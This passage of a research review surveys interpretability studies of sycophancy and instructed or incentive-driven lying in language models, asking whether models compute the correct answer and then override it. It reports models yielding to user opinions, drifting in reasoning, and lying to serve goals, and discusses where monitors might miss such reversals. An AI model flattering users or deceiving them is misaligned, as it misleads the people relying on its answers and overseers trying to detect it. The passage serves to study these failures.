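Each head contains only part of the instruction. For example, one raises the logit of the next digit up, while another raises the logits of all digits above the ordinary sum. Ye and colleagues took the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones and added them to a prompt that only required repeating a digit (2=2, 3=). Together, they shifted the model's preference from the repeated digit towards the one above it.

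The ablation results are much clearer than those for false labels. With 16 examples, the full model gave the shifted answer 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the six heads' outputs with those from an ordinary-sum prompt, it gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Setting the six heads' outputs to zero or to their average gave the same result as copying, so the rest of the network had evidently computed the ordinary sum itself, rather than receiving it from the other prompt.

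Logit-lens readings fit this account. The readings for ordinary and shifted prompts start to differ clearly after layer 25, and the logit of 6 drops sharply relative to that of 7 after layer 38. These are averages over 100 prompts, so they don't show how many runs had 6 ahead. Still, this late change of answer involves no deception, and the causal evidence for it is better than for most proposed overrides.

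The same six heads matter in other tasks. In one, the examples shift every multiple-choice answer by one letter, so if the ordinary answer is B, the model should answer C. This task closely resembles the experiments in which a user favours the wrong letter. Removing the heads sharply reduced the shifted answers and restored many of the ordinary ones, although some shifting remained.

In base-8 addition, the late change corrects the early answer instead of making it wrong. For example, 13+35 is 50 in base 8, while ordinary addition gives 48. Ye and colleagues tried 100 sums in which both digits needed changing. The model changed both in 16 cases and left the ordinary sum untouched in 68. Without the six heads, it left all 100 untouched. In most of the errors, the late change didn't happen, so a monitor looking for late reversals would miss them.

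Ye and colleagues warn that removing such heads to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities. They also suggest that sycophancy might work similarly, with the model inferring from the context a function that modifies its beliefs, but they didn't test this.

### English words on the way to Chinese

Translation is another harmless case. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, asked Llama-2 models to translate single words, such as the French "fleur" into Chinese. The models correctly output "花", but the logit lens showed the English "flower" in the middle layers. The researchers chose mostly single-token words so they could read the probabilities of the two versions directly.

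In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither the English nor the Chinese version had a noticeable probability in layers 1 to 40. English dominated in layers 41 to 70 and Chinese in layers 71 to 80. The pattern was similar when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. It was weaker when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word. In that task, Chinese rose alongside English.

On a lens plot this looks just like an override, with one answer taking a clear lead and another replacing it near the output. Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that "flower" appears because English words lie closest to the model's concepts, owing to a training text that was about 90% English, rather than because the model answers in English and then translates. They measured how much of the residual stream lies along directions that matter for predicting tokens, relative to a typical token's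 own vector. The figure was about 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as Chinese took over. The lens therefore couldn't show most of the middle-layer vector, which could have included the concept of a flower and the fact that the answer should be in Chinese.

In an apparent override, too, a token can lead on the logit lens because it is the nearest readable word to an unfinished representation, even if the model was not about to give it as an answer. Wendler and colleagues report no ablation that would separate these two possibilities. They also avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the final output, so it would tend to translate an English state into the Chinese answer and hide the effect. The tuned lens might hide part of a real override for the same reason.

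Later work suggests that the intermediate language depends on training. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) compares several newer models and finds that Gemma-2-27B passes through English the most, while the more multilingual Aya-23-35B does so less. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites evidence that models trained mainly on Japanese default to Japanese. Researchers still disagree about what the readings mean, and *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) describes two views: that the models' concepts lie close to their main training language, and that they are independent of any language. Patching experiments cited in *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) support the second view. In them, models settled the output language before the concept, and researchers could change one without the other. If so, the model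 may already be set to answer in Chinese when the lens shows "flower". The title of *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) also raises the possibility that the method of reading produces the apparent English.

### Revising an answer for a good reason

Models should also change their answers when they receive better information. Suppose a model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, then reads a reference note and switches to Max Bruch. This is a correction, though the change in output resembles giving in to a user. Two studies from 2026 compare the two behaviours directly.

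In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on four datasets. When a model's first answer was correct, they sent a message that suggested a wrong answer without evidence and asked "Are you sure?". When the first answer was wrong, they sent a note with supporting evidence. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B the rates were 17.1% and 53.7%, so a model can resist pressure fairly well and still accept evidence.

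Training a model to resist pressure or to accept evidence often affected the other behaviour too. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset, it gave in 32.9 points less often but also corrected errors about 50 points less often. On a set of maths problems, training it to accept evidence made it correct errors 15.0 points more often but also give in 11.7 points more often. Training on both goals together reduced this trade-off but didn't remove it.

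Ma and colleagues estimated how much each MLP neuron and attention head contributed to the shift between the correct and wrong answers, and compared the top 50 neurons and top 50 heads for each behaviour. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, the two behaviours shared 32 to 45 of these neurons and 26 to 35 of these heads, depending on the model. The average changes in the residual stream also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.40 and 0.84 across models and datasets (0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones).

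These overlaps may be somewhat inflated. Ma and colleagues compared both kinds of message with a run that had no second message, and any follow-up, even an irrelevant one, might activate some of the same components. A neutral second message would have been a useful control. They also ranked components by the absolute size of their contribution, so a general-purpose component near the output could appear on both lists.

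In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) avoid some of these problems by changing the model's weights. They first tested four commercial models on questions accompanied by a claim from the user or another source. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claimed answer 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. The suggested answer was correct in half of these cases, so some of Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy was a failure to accept good corrections. Prompts and other measures meant to reduce sycophancy also lowered trust in credible sources. The two reductions were correlated at 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in two open ones.

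In the open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Shapira and colleagues then looked for individual weights that support sycophancy. For a weight $w$ and a loss $\ell$ that is low when a sycophantic response is likely, setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly

$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

A large positive value means removing the weight should make the sycophantic response less likely. They averaged the value over 512 sycophantic responses, excluded the weights most important for neutral questions and general instructions, and zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that remained, out of several billion in the model. On new questions with familiar wording, Llama's rate of giving in fell from 57.4% to 37.5%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size left it at 57.4%.

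The same pruning made Llama less responsive to good evidence. When Llama's first answer was wrong and a reliable source gave the correct one, the log-odds of the correct answer rose by 6.14 in the original model and by 2.86 in the pruned model. Most general abilities changed little. Neither the examples used to choose the weights nor those used to protect other abilities involved outside sources, so this is good evidence that the two behaviours depend partly on the same weights.

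Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. The new set shared 30.2% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Qwen and 38.8% in Llama. A set chosen for recalling facts shared about 1%. Two sycophancy sets built from different examples shared 69.9% in Qwen and 84.7% in Llama, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. By this measure, yielding and updating overlap a little under half as much as they would if they were the same behaviour.

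### Whether honest processing looks different

Honest processing can show the same late reversal, contrary to an assumption behind the argument for a shared signature. Shifted addition changes the answer late in the network with no dishonesty involved, and translation produces a similar lens plot. The two 2026 studies did not track the answer layer by layer, so they don't show that a model switches away from the answer favored in earlier layers when it accepts good evidence. They do show that a detector built on the components behind yielding could also respond to warranted corrections.

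A weaker version of the premise could still be true if harmful changes differ measurably from useful ones. This is possible because the weights involved overlap only partly. Shapira and colleagues also found that their cut barely affected the ability to learn arbitrary labels from examples. This suggests that learning a labelling rule and accepting a claim rely on partly different weights, even though both can lead to a wrong answer.

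Attempts to separate yielding from updating have had limited success. Ma and colleagues removed the shared part of the two directions before steering the models with them. This raised the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding from 5 to 10 out of 36. A detector would face a similar problem, and testing it only against plain questions would make it look better than it is. Comparing against runs in which the model is right to change its answer late would be a harder and more informative test.

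## Whether sycophantic models first form the correct answer

When a user states a wrong answer along with the question, the evidence mostly suggests that the user's opinion pre-empts the correct answer. The opinion reaches the last token position before any answer does, and the correct answer never takes a clear lead. Two other forms of sycophancy are closer to overriding a correct answer. The model may give up a correct answer because the user doubts it, or drift towards the user's answer while reasoning in writing.

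### A turning point without an early lead

Wang and colleagues tested seven models of similar size, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They preceded each question with an opinion that named a wrong option, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate how often the opinion changed a correct answer to a wrong one. A model that ignored the opinion and guessed at random would still agree with it a quarter of the time.

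Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference, changing agreement by at most 4.4% in any one model. Grammatical person had a larger effect, as "I believe" produced 13.6% more agreement on average than "they believe".

In Llama-3.1-8B, the correct and wrong answers get similar Decision Scores through the first ten layers, with or without a user's opinion in the prompt. Around layers 16 to 19, the correct answer pulls ahead in runs without an opinion, and the user's answer pulls ahead in runs with one. Wang and colleagues call layer 19 the turning point, but it marks where these two sets of runs differ, not where the correct answer loses an earlier lead. They write that in runs with an opinion the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer", and that the opinion prevents a preference that would otherwise develop, which is pre-emption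 despite the paper's title. The curves are averages, so they could hide some runs in which the correct answer has a real early lead.

Wang and colleagues also describe a second stage. They compare the full lens distributions of the two kinds of run using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which stays near zero until the last layers and then rises steeply. They interpret the rise as a deeper change in the model's representations. There may be a simpler explanation, because the divergence covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the opinion lowers D's share of the four letters' combined probability from 81% to 11% and raises B's from 11% to 81%. If the four letters hold all the probability, the divergence is about 1.4. If they hold only 1% of it, as they might in a middle layer, the same swap gives 0.014. The late rise could therefore come from the earlier switch, which adds more to the divergence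 as the letters gain probability.

The patching results don't settle the matter either. Wang and colleagues copied activations between plain and opinion runs at the layer where they report peak divergence, layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen, though elsewhere they put Llama's peak at around layer 23. Copying plain activations into opinion runs reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%. But layer 32 is Llama's last layer, so the patch probably copied a finished answer from one run to the other. Patching at layer 19 or earlier would have revealed more about how the answer forms.

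### How an opinion reaches the answer

Chen and colleagues looked at those earlier layers. They began with 2,476 science, medicine and engineering questions and kept those that the model answered correctly, even after they swapped the options' letters or texts. They then tried each of the three wrong options as the user's opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least one wrong opinion changed the answer on 32.8% of the remaining questions. That is well below Wang and colleagues' rates, even though each answer had three chances to change. This is probably in part because the filter removed questions that the model couldn't answer reliably.

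When the answer changes from D to B, many components change with it, and most of them may have nothing to do with the opinion. As a control, Chen and colleagues removed the opinion from the helium question and swapped the letters of helium and hydrogen without moving the answer texts, so that (B) became correct. The output also changes from D to B in this control, but without an opinion in the prompt.

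Through layer 16, the logit lens gives all four letters a probability near 0.25 in both plain and opinion runs. In the plain runs, the correct letter then rises from 0.23 at layer 16 to above 0.4 at layer 17. In the opinion runs, the user's letter rises there instead. The same happens after layer 17 in Mistral-7B and after layer 27 in Gemma-2-9B.

Patching shows that the opinion influences the last position several layers before the lens can read an answer there. Chen and colleagues copied the last position's residual stream from the plain run into the label-swapped run, one layer at a time. This had almost no effect before layer 17, and then the original letter came back abruptly. When they copied it into the opinion run instead, the effect began at around layer 12.

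Chen and colleagues then patched individual attention heads and found two groups. Heads after layer 16 affected the answer in both the opinion run and the control, and the sizes of the two effects were closely correlated (0.85). These "answer retrieval heads" seem to fetch whichever answer the model is about to give. Some earlier heads mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion, and the paper calls the most influential of these "opinion heads". Across all the early heads, the correlation was only 0.26.

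Replacing the outputs of four opinion heads with their plain-run outputs cut Llama's sycophantic answers from 100% of the selected questions to 13.5%. The signal is more spread out in the other two models, where replacing the outputs of ten heads still left 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma. Ablation gave similar results. Zeroing a single opinion head in Llama raised accuracy under the opinion by up to 44 points and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6. Zeroing the best single head raised accuracy under the opinion by 16.0 points in Mistral and 17.8 in Gemma.

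This ablation restores the correct answer without using anything from another run, but it doesn't show an override. The opinion heads act before the letters separate, so they can't have reversed a lead visible in the lens. The later heads show no sign of a reversal either. Linear probes could decode the correct answer from the retrieval heads in plain runs and the user's answer from the same heads in opinion runs. The opinion seems to redirect retrieval before the model retrieves helium.

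The opinion heads carry something like a pointer to the user's choice. Chen and colleagues copied these heads' outputs into unrelated trivia questions to test whether the wrong answer would transfer. The effect was about a fifth as large as for retrieval heads, which suggests that the signal depends on the prompt it came from. The heads also don't simply copy a word, because when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user named it.

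The label-swap control shows when the model chooses a letter, but the model could have chosen the content earlier. Helium keeps its text and its place on the list, so a vector that already encoded "helium" or "the fourth option" by layer 14 would be much the same in both runs, and copying it across would change nothing. The opinion heads encode the correct answer only weakly in plain runs, but other components might hold it. The experiments do rule out fairly well, at least on average, an early lead for the correct letter in output-ready form.

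Chen and colleagues also compared Llama-3.1-8B with its base model, the version before training as an assistant. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both. The ten strongest early heads in the assistant version had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The strongest retrieval heads barely changed. Assistant training therefore seems to have amplified an opinion signal already present in the base model. If it had added a late stage that overrides correct answers, the later heads would probably have changed more.

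### When the user only expresses doubt

The mechanism looks different when the user names no alternative. The model first answers (D), and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama then switched to another option on 38.6% of the questions it knew, Mistral on 10.7%, and Gemma on 0.8%, which left too few Gemma cases to analyse.

Chen and colleagues copied each head's output from just before the model's first answer to just before its second. When the user disagreed without proposing an alternative, only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion, and the correlation across early heads was 0.27. Eight of ten were the same when the user disagreed in a second turn and proposed a specific wrong answer, so the different result comes from the missing alternative rather than the extra turn.

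Several of the heads specific to doubt strongly encode the original correct answer after the user's challenge. Restoring their earlier outputs also moves the model back towards that answer. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads pick up the correct answer and suppress it. This is closer to an override than anything in the stated-opinion experiments, because when the model ends up wrong, components that help produce the error still encode the correct answer.

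It still falls short in two ways. First, these heads also come before the critical layer, and patching and probing them doesn't show that the correct answer ever led at the last position. Second, the correct answer already appears in the model's first reply. A head could read "(D)" there, without any information about whether D is correct, and suppress it simply because the user objected. Challenging the model after a wrong first answer would help separate these explanations. If the same heads suppressed that answer too, they would be responding to the model's earlier reply rather than to a representation of the correct answer.

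*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. When challenged with the same kind of doubt on TruthfulQA, Gemma-3-4B switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 21% of the questions, but from wrong to correct on 11%. The heads that best predicted a harmful switch attended unusually strongly to the user's words of doubt.

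Genadi and colleagues then trained probes on these heads and steered the heads' activations away from the sycophantic direction. Accuracy after the challenge rose from 42.6% to 53.6% in Gemma and from 37.2% to 49.3% in Llama-3.2-3B, so the models could still give the correct answer. But under the same steering, their first answers were correct 54.8% and 51.2% of the time, and a model that just repeated its first answer would be nearly as accurate after the challenge as these models were.

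### A gap that shrinks in small models

Pandey makes the most direct case that models detect the user's error and then override it. Pandey gave each model 200 pairs of prompts of the form "I believe the answer to 'q' is X. Am I correct?", with a wrong opinion in one prompt of each pair and a correct opinion in the other. The lens measure, DIFF, is the gap in log-odds between trials in which the model rejected the wrong opinion and trials in which it accepted it.

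| Model | Layers | Highest DIFF | Final DIFF | Peak above final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 20.12 (layer 19) | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 6.60 (layer 30) | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1.86 (layer 80) | 1.86 | 0% |

Pandey suggests that in larger models the override spreads over so many layers that no single drop is visible. None of the reported peak or final DIFF values is negative, so they show no sign of a reversal. But the final DIFF could hardly be negative, because Pandey sorted the trials by the model's final reply, so at the output the disagreeing trials must favour disagreement more than the agreeing ones. This would be true whether or not the agreeing trials had ever favoured the correct reply.

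Pandey also shuffled the group labels 1,000 times to see how large a DIFF could arise by chance. The real value exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones at 56% of the layers in Gemma, 76% in Mistral and 31% in Llama. This shows that the two groups differ, but not that either switched from one answer to the other. DIFF would also shrink if the last layers made every prediction less extreme. The trend with size is hard to interpret because the three models come from different families.

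Other results better support the idea that models internally represent the error. When Pandey zeroed 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B that respond to false claims, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on isolated statements barely changed. These heads seem to reduce agreement with wrong opinions. Qwen3-8B is a more telling case because it agreed with every wrong opinion in one test. A probe trained to separate wrong opinions from correct ones in that model nevertheless also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. Something related to the error was therefore probably present in the model even when it agreed.

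This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues. Pandey asks the model to judge a claim, whereas they ask it to pick an option, which it can do by choosing the one the user suggested without checking whether it is right. Chen and colleagues also suspect that the heads Pandey found reflect truthfulness and not the user's opinion, since Pandey found them by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones. Some of a model's heads could register that "hydrogen" is wrong without "helium" ever being the model's top answer.

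### Pressure from other models

Kumarappan and Mujoo studied a stronger form of pressure, in which three other models argue for the same wrong answer. For example, when asked plainly what Kant considered good without qualification, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answers "a good will", but it switches to "right action" after reading the arguments. They used 400 humanities questions and varied how the arguments reached the model. They also trained a probe to identify the letter of the correct answer on runs without the arguments, then applied it unchanged to runs with them.

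| Source of the wrong answer | Answers that became wrong | Probe accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Three named models, in the user's turn | 75.75% | 18.75% |
| The same arguments, in the model's own turns | 97.75% | 1.5% |
| A plain assertion by the user | 44.0% | 35.5% |
| Three unnamed views, with no claim of consensus | 35.75% | 63.0% |

In the first two rows the probe's accuracy falls below 25%, which Kumarappan and Mujoo take as a sign that the wrong answer has replaced the correct one. That seems right as a description of the last layer, but by then the probe is close to reading the output itself. Its scores of 18.75% in the first condition and 1.5% in the second are not far from the model's own accuracy of 24.25% and 2.25%. One would expect a low score there from any wrong answer, whether or not the model formed the correct one first.

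In the patching experiments, pressure lowered the correct answer's average probability by 0.764. Copying in the residual stream from the plain run recovered none of this loss at layers 10 to 12, 0.289 at layer 14 and 0.668 at layer 16. The pressure therefore acts over roughly the same layers as the opinion in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and much of its effect is in place before the letters separate. This fits pre-emption better than a late override.

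Kumarappan and Mujoo nevertheless describe the mechanism as suppression. Their evidence comes from resetting sparse-autoencoder features that pressure had changed. Resetting only the features whose activation had fallen lowered the wrong answer's probability by 15.6 points, while resetting only those whose activation had risen did almost nothing. So pressure seems to work mainly by weakening features that are active in plain runs. But "fallen" here means lower than in the plain run, and a feature can be lower because it never became active under pressure.

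They also tested base models from four families. On questions that both the base and assistant versions could answer correctly, the base model gave in at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons. Training on human preferences therefore probably did not create the weakness, although it may strengthen particular attention heads, as Chen and colleagues found for stated opinions. The simplest remedy was to have one of the three other models argue for the correct answer, which reduced the share of answers that became wrong from 75.75% to 5.25%.

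### Attention heads or a single weight matrix

Most of these studies trace sycophancy to attention. Kumarappan and Mujoo found no measurable contribution from the MLPs in layers 14 to 18, and Genadi and colleagues could detect sycophancy in MLP activations but could not reliably reduce it by steering them. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, instead traces sycophancy to the dominant directions of one MLP weight matrix in ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Shrinking these directions lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 points, and amplifying them in one test raised it by 18 points on neutral prompts. The exception was Mistral-7B, where compliance was spread across the matrix and the edit failed.

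The studies may disagree partly because their methods differ. Chen and colleagues changed what individual heads write at the last position, while editing a weight matrix changes the computation at every position, including the tokens where the user states the opinion. An MLP could help form the opinion signal at those tokens, and attention heads could then carry it to the last position. The studies also use different kinds of pressure, which matters because even a stated opinion and a simple "Are you sure?" rely on largely different heads. Researchers would need to run both interventions on the same models and prompts to settle the question.

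### Changing course during written reasoning

In all the results so far, the model answers almost at once. A model that reasons in writing has more chances to change which answer it favors, because each sentence it writes becomes part of the input for the next. It can then favor the correct answer at one point in the text and a different one later, without any reversal between layers at a single position.

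Feng and colleagues first measured how reasoning affects sycophancy. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B got right without a suggestion from the user, it adopted a wrong suggestion 38.3% of the time when it answered directly and 8.2% when it reasoned first. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 50.5% and 25.1%. But in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older commercial model, reasoning raised the rate from 8.1% to 17.2%.

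They then used the tuned lens on the open models to compare the answer each model gives without a hint with the sycophantic answer. At the first output token, neither answer had a clear advantage in the early layers, and a preference emerged only in the middle to late layers. With a hint in the prompt, the final layer already leaned towards the sycophantic answer. This supports the logit-lens studies.

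Feng and colleagues divided each reasoning text into ten equal parts and repeated the lens reading along the way. They sorted the cases by the model's answers with and without reasoning. Where reasoning had introduced the sycophantic answer, the readings started closer to the original answer and moved steadily towards the user's. Where reasoning had removed sycophancy, they moved the other way. The sorting partly guarantees this pattern, because it fixes the final answer and makes the opposite starting point likely. The gradual movement in between is more informative and suggests that the prompt alone doesn't determine the answer.

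The written reasoning sometimes shows the same change. The most common flaw in sycophantic answers to factual questions was inconsistency. The reasoning supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded in favour of the user's. When reasoning corrected the bias, the text rarely described the user's suggestion as a mistake.

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, tried to find the sentence at which a model commits itself. The experiment used four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and school science questions that each model could usually answer. Before each question came a conversation that gave the user a personal stake in the wrong answer. Duszenko cut the model's reasoning after each sentence, generated 20 new continuations from that point, and counted how many reached the correct answer. The importance of sentence $s_k$ is the drop in accuracy that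 it causes:

$$\text{Imp}(s_k) = \text{acc}(s_1, \ldots, s_{k-1}) - \text{acc}(s_1, \ldots, s_k)$$

A sentence that lowers accuracy by at least 50 percentage points counts as a "sycophantic anchor". For example, if 16 of 20 continuations are correct before a sentence and 4 of 20 are correct after it, the sentence's importance (the drop in accuracy) is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it counts as an anchor.

In one case, a user whose grandmother lost her village to a tsunami suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation are typical of tectonic plate boundaries. The correct answer is earthquakes and volcanoes. Duszenko asked the model for its answer after each sentence it wrote, and tracked the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer. The model clearly favoured the correct answer at first. In its fifth sentence it mentioned the destroyed village and leaned towards the user's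 answer, and the log ratio fell from +5.4 to −2.4.

This is the clearest reversal in the sycophancy studies. In the run that ends wrong, the correct answer first leads at the model's actual output, and a later step overturns it. Removing an anchor and generating the rest again often brings the correct answer back, which resembles the third condition for an override. But the reversal happens between sentences, so it isn't evidence about whether late layers replace an answer from the middle ones. A monitor could look for the reversal by asking for the model's current answer during its reasoning.

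The change may not be a single event either. The importances in one response add up to its starting accuracy minus its final accuracy, which can't exceed 1. A response can therefore contain at most two anchors with an importance of 0.5 unless accuracy recovers in between. Duszenko counted 1,462 anchors in 509 responses from the Llama-based model, nearly three per response, so some responses must have moved back towards the correct answer and then away from it again.

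Duszenko also trained probes to detect an approaching anchor. Their accuracy rose from 55–68% at the end of the prompt (guessing gives 50%) to 73–78% at the anchor. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it. The increase supports a gradual build-up, but the 68% accuracy in the smallest model suggests that the prompt already contains some of the signal.

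Sycophantic anchors were also easier to tell from neutral sentences than sentences that committed a model to the correct answer were. The difference was 13.5 points in the Llama-based model and 3 to 6 points in the others. Duszenko proposes that a sycophantic model has to suppress what it knows, and that this leaves a trace in its activations. The study doesn't test this directly. Wording could explain some of the difference, since the word "user" appears ten times as often in sycophantic anchors as in correct ones. A classifier that saw only the text did worse than the probe in the Llama-based model (76.7% against 91.9%), about equally well in the larger Qwen model, and better in Falcon-H1R. Duszenko suggests testing the hypothesis by checking whether the trace is stronger when the model is more confident of the correct answer, and whether it appears mainly in the layers that select an answer.

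## Deliberate falsehood

When researchers instruct a language model to lie about simple facts, it appears to work out the truth first and use it to choose a false answer, which fits the overwriting hypothesis. But the lie forms early, partly at tokens before the reply begins, and there is little evidence that the correct answer is ever the top candidate at the position where the model responds.

### Instructions, goals and training

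Instructed lying is easier to study than lies that serve a goal or errors that come from training. Changing one sentence of the prompt produces a matched honest run, the model lies on most items when told to, and its answer can be a single word.

Lying on request is the kind of deliberate falsehood least like the main concern, which is models that mislead people who want the truth, such as a sales agent that hides a product's defects. A model that lies on request is obeying, and whoever wrote the request knows that the answer is false. A model that lies without being told to must first work out that a falsehood would help, a step that an instruction to lie supplies. Mechanically, an instructed lie may have less in common with that behavior than with the shifted sums that Ye and colleagues studied, where the prompt sets a rule for altering an ordinary answer.

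The two also differ in how often they happen. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares agents that only have an incentive to lie with agents that receive an instruction. Gemini-2.5-Flash lied 9.38% of the time in the first case and 87.50% in the second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 53.12% and 85.94%. The two models look alike when told to lie, but one lies almost six times as often as the other when left to itself. (The instructed prompt also contained a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction alone may not explain the increase.)

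### Told to lie about true-or-false statements

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) extended Halawi and colleagues' work on false labels to explicit instructions to lie in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, an early study of the mechanism. They asked Llama-2-70B-chat, which has 80 layers, whether simple statements were true or false. They kept only statements that a much smaller model judged correctly with a probability above 0.85. They also started the 70B model's reply with words such as "The statement is definitely", because otherwise the model, when told to lie, tended to answer "False" whatever the statement.

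With the best honest prompts, the model answered correctly more than 95% of the time, and with the best lying prompts, often less than 5%. When there are two options, a model that ignored the truth would score about 50%, so a model that scores below 5% must be using the truth value. This inference fails for an open question such as the capital of Australia, because almost any city the model named would be wrong.

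Campbell and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a statement was true from the output of each attention head at the last position. In the early and middle layers, many probes trained on honest runs also worked on lying runs, with accuracies of up to about 90%. After about layer 23, many had accuracies as low as 10% on lying runs, and the weights of probes trained on honest runs pointed in nearly the opposite direction to those of probes trained on lying runs. One explanation they offer is that the model estimates whether the statement is true and then negates that estimate around layers 19 to 23.

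Patching pointed to the same five layers. When Campbell and colleagues copied the attention outputs of layers 19 to 23 at the last 25 tokens from honest runs into lying runs, accuracy rose from 2% to 63%. They then left heads out of the patch one at a time and found 46, or 0.9% of the model's heads, that made a difference. Patching only those 46 raised accuracy to 83%. They chose the heads using 50 statements and one lying prompt, but the same patch also raised accuracy from 2.5% to 98.1% with a differently worded lying prompt.

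This is good evidence that a few heads control instructed lying, but it doesn't show an override. Campbell and colleagues also measured how much each layer's attention output contributes directly to the gap between the logits of "True" and "False". Layers before 40 contributed almost nothing, and most of the contribution came from layers 45 to 75. The truth directions therefore flip about 20 layers before attention starts to affect the output logits directly. Decoding the activations at the flip would be very unlikely to favor the correct answer, unless the MLPs, which this measurement leaves out, had already put it ahead. The patches also brought in activations from honest runs, so they may have supplied the correct answer instead of uncovering it.

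The flip also happens at positions before the last one. The table shows accuracy on scientific facts under the original lying prompt when Campbell and colleagues patched the 46 heads over different numbers of final tokens.

| Final tokens patched | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| 1 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 35.2% |
| 10 | 35.2% |
| 15 | 70.4% |
| 25 | 83.0% |

Patching these heads at the last token alone has very little effect, so most of their contribution to the lie must come from earlier tokens.

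Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, conclude something closer to late overwriting. They told Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to assess statements incorrectly, and trained probes to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False". In Llama the probes were most accurate near layer 14. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal survives and that later layers change the choice of token, but note that probes can't prove causation.

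The probe results aren't really evidence of late overwriting either. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction. Under the lying instruction, a model that complies says "True" exactly when the statement is false, so a probe could be detecting either whether the statement is true or which lie the model is about to tell. High accuracy at layer 14 is what we would see if the lie were already determined by then. They also found that sparse-autoencoder features in Llama differ most between truthful and deceptive prompts at around layers 10 to 15, which again points to an early change.

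### Preparing the lie before the reply begins

Huan and colleagues traced instructed lies across tokens as well as layers. A chat model's prompt ends with a few formatting tokens: a marker that ends the user's message, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", and a marker that closes the header. The reply starts after the last of these. In their main example, the prompt tells Llama-3.1-8B to answer in one word and to lie, then asks for the capital of Australia. The logit lens shows the following:

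1. At the question mark, the late layers favour "Canberra" quite confidently. The last layer then switches to the marker that ends the message.
2. At the marker that opens the header, the readings waver between "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth". The last layer then switches to "assistant".
3. At the final formatting token, the model predicts "Melbourne", which becomes its answer.

The chat format requires the last-layer switches at the first two positions, and similar switches occur when the model tells the truth.

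To find out which steps matter for lying, Huan and colleagues set MLP outputs at the formatting tokens to zero, five layers at a time. Doing this in roughly layers 1 to 15 made the model much worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. It had little effect when the prompt asked for the truth, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the result. They then blocked attention between particular tokens and found that information from the subject of the question ("Australia") reaches the formatting tokens at around layer 10, and information from the words that ask for a lie reaches them at layers 11 to 12. The result moves to the last position at around layer 13.

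Few heads take part in instructed lying. Huan and colleagues zeroed the 64 heads in layers 13 and 15 one at a time, and most made almost no difference. They used a greedy search to find 12 heads whose removal ended instructed lying. The search picks the most damaging head, then repeatedly adds the head that does the most damage together with those already picked. Removing 20 heads also changed longer answers. When told to make up an answer about who Jeff Bezos is, the intact model described a line cook from New Orleans, and the model without those heads described the founder of Amazon. Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, showed a similar pattern, but in layers 13 to 23.

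At first sight, the "Canberra" reading meets the first condition for an override, because the correct answer leads in an output-ready form during a run that ends in a lie. The trouble is where it leads. A state at layer $\ell$ and token $i$ can influence the attention output at layer $\ell'$ and a later token $j$ only if

$$i < j \quad \text{and} \quad \ell < \ell'$$

"Canberra" becomes readable in the late layers at the question mark, but the last position picks up the lie at around layer 13. So the readable "Canberra" comes too late to be the answer that the lie replaced, even though its token comes first in the text. (An earlier form of it, invisible to the lens, might still have fed into the lie.)

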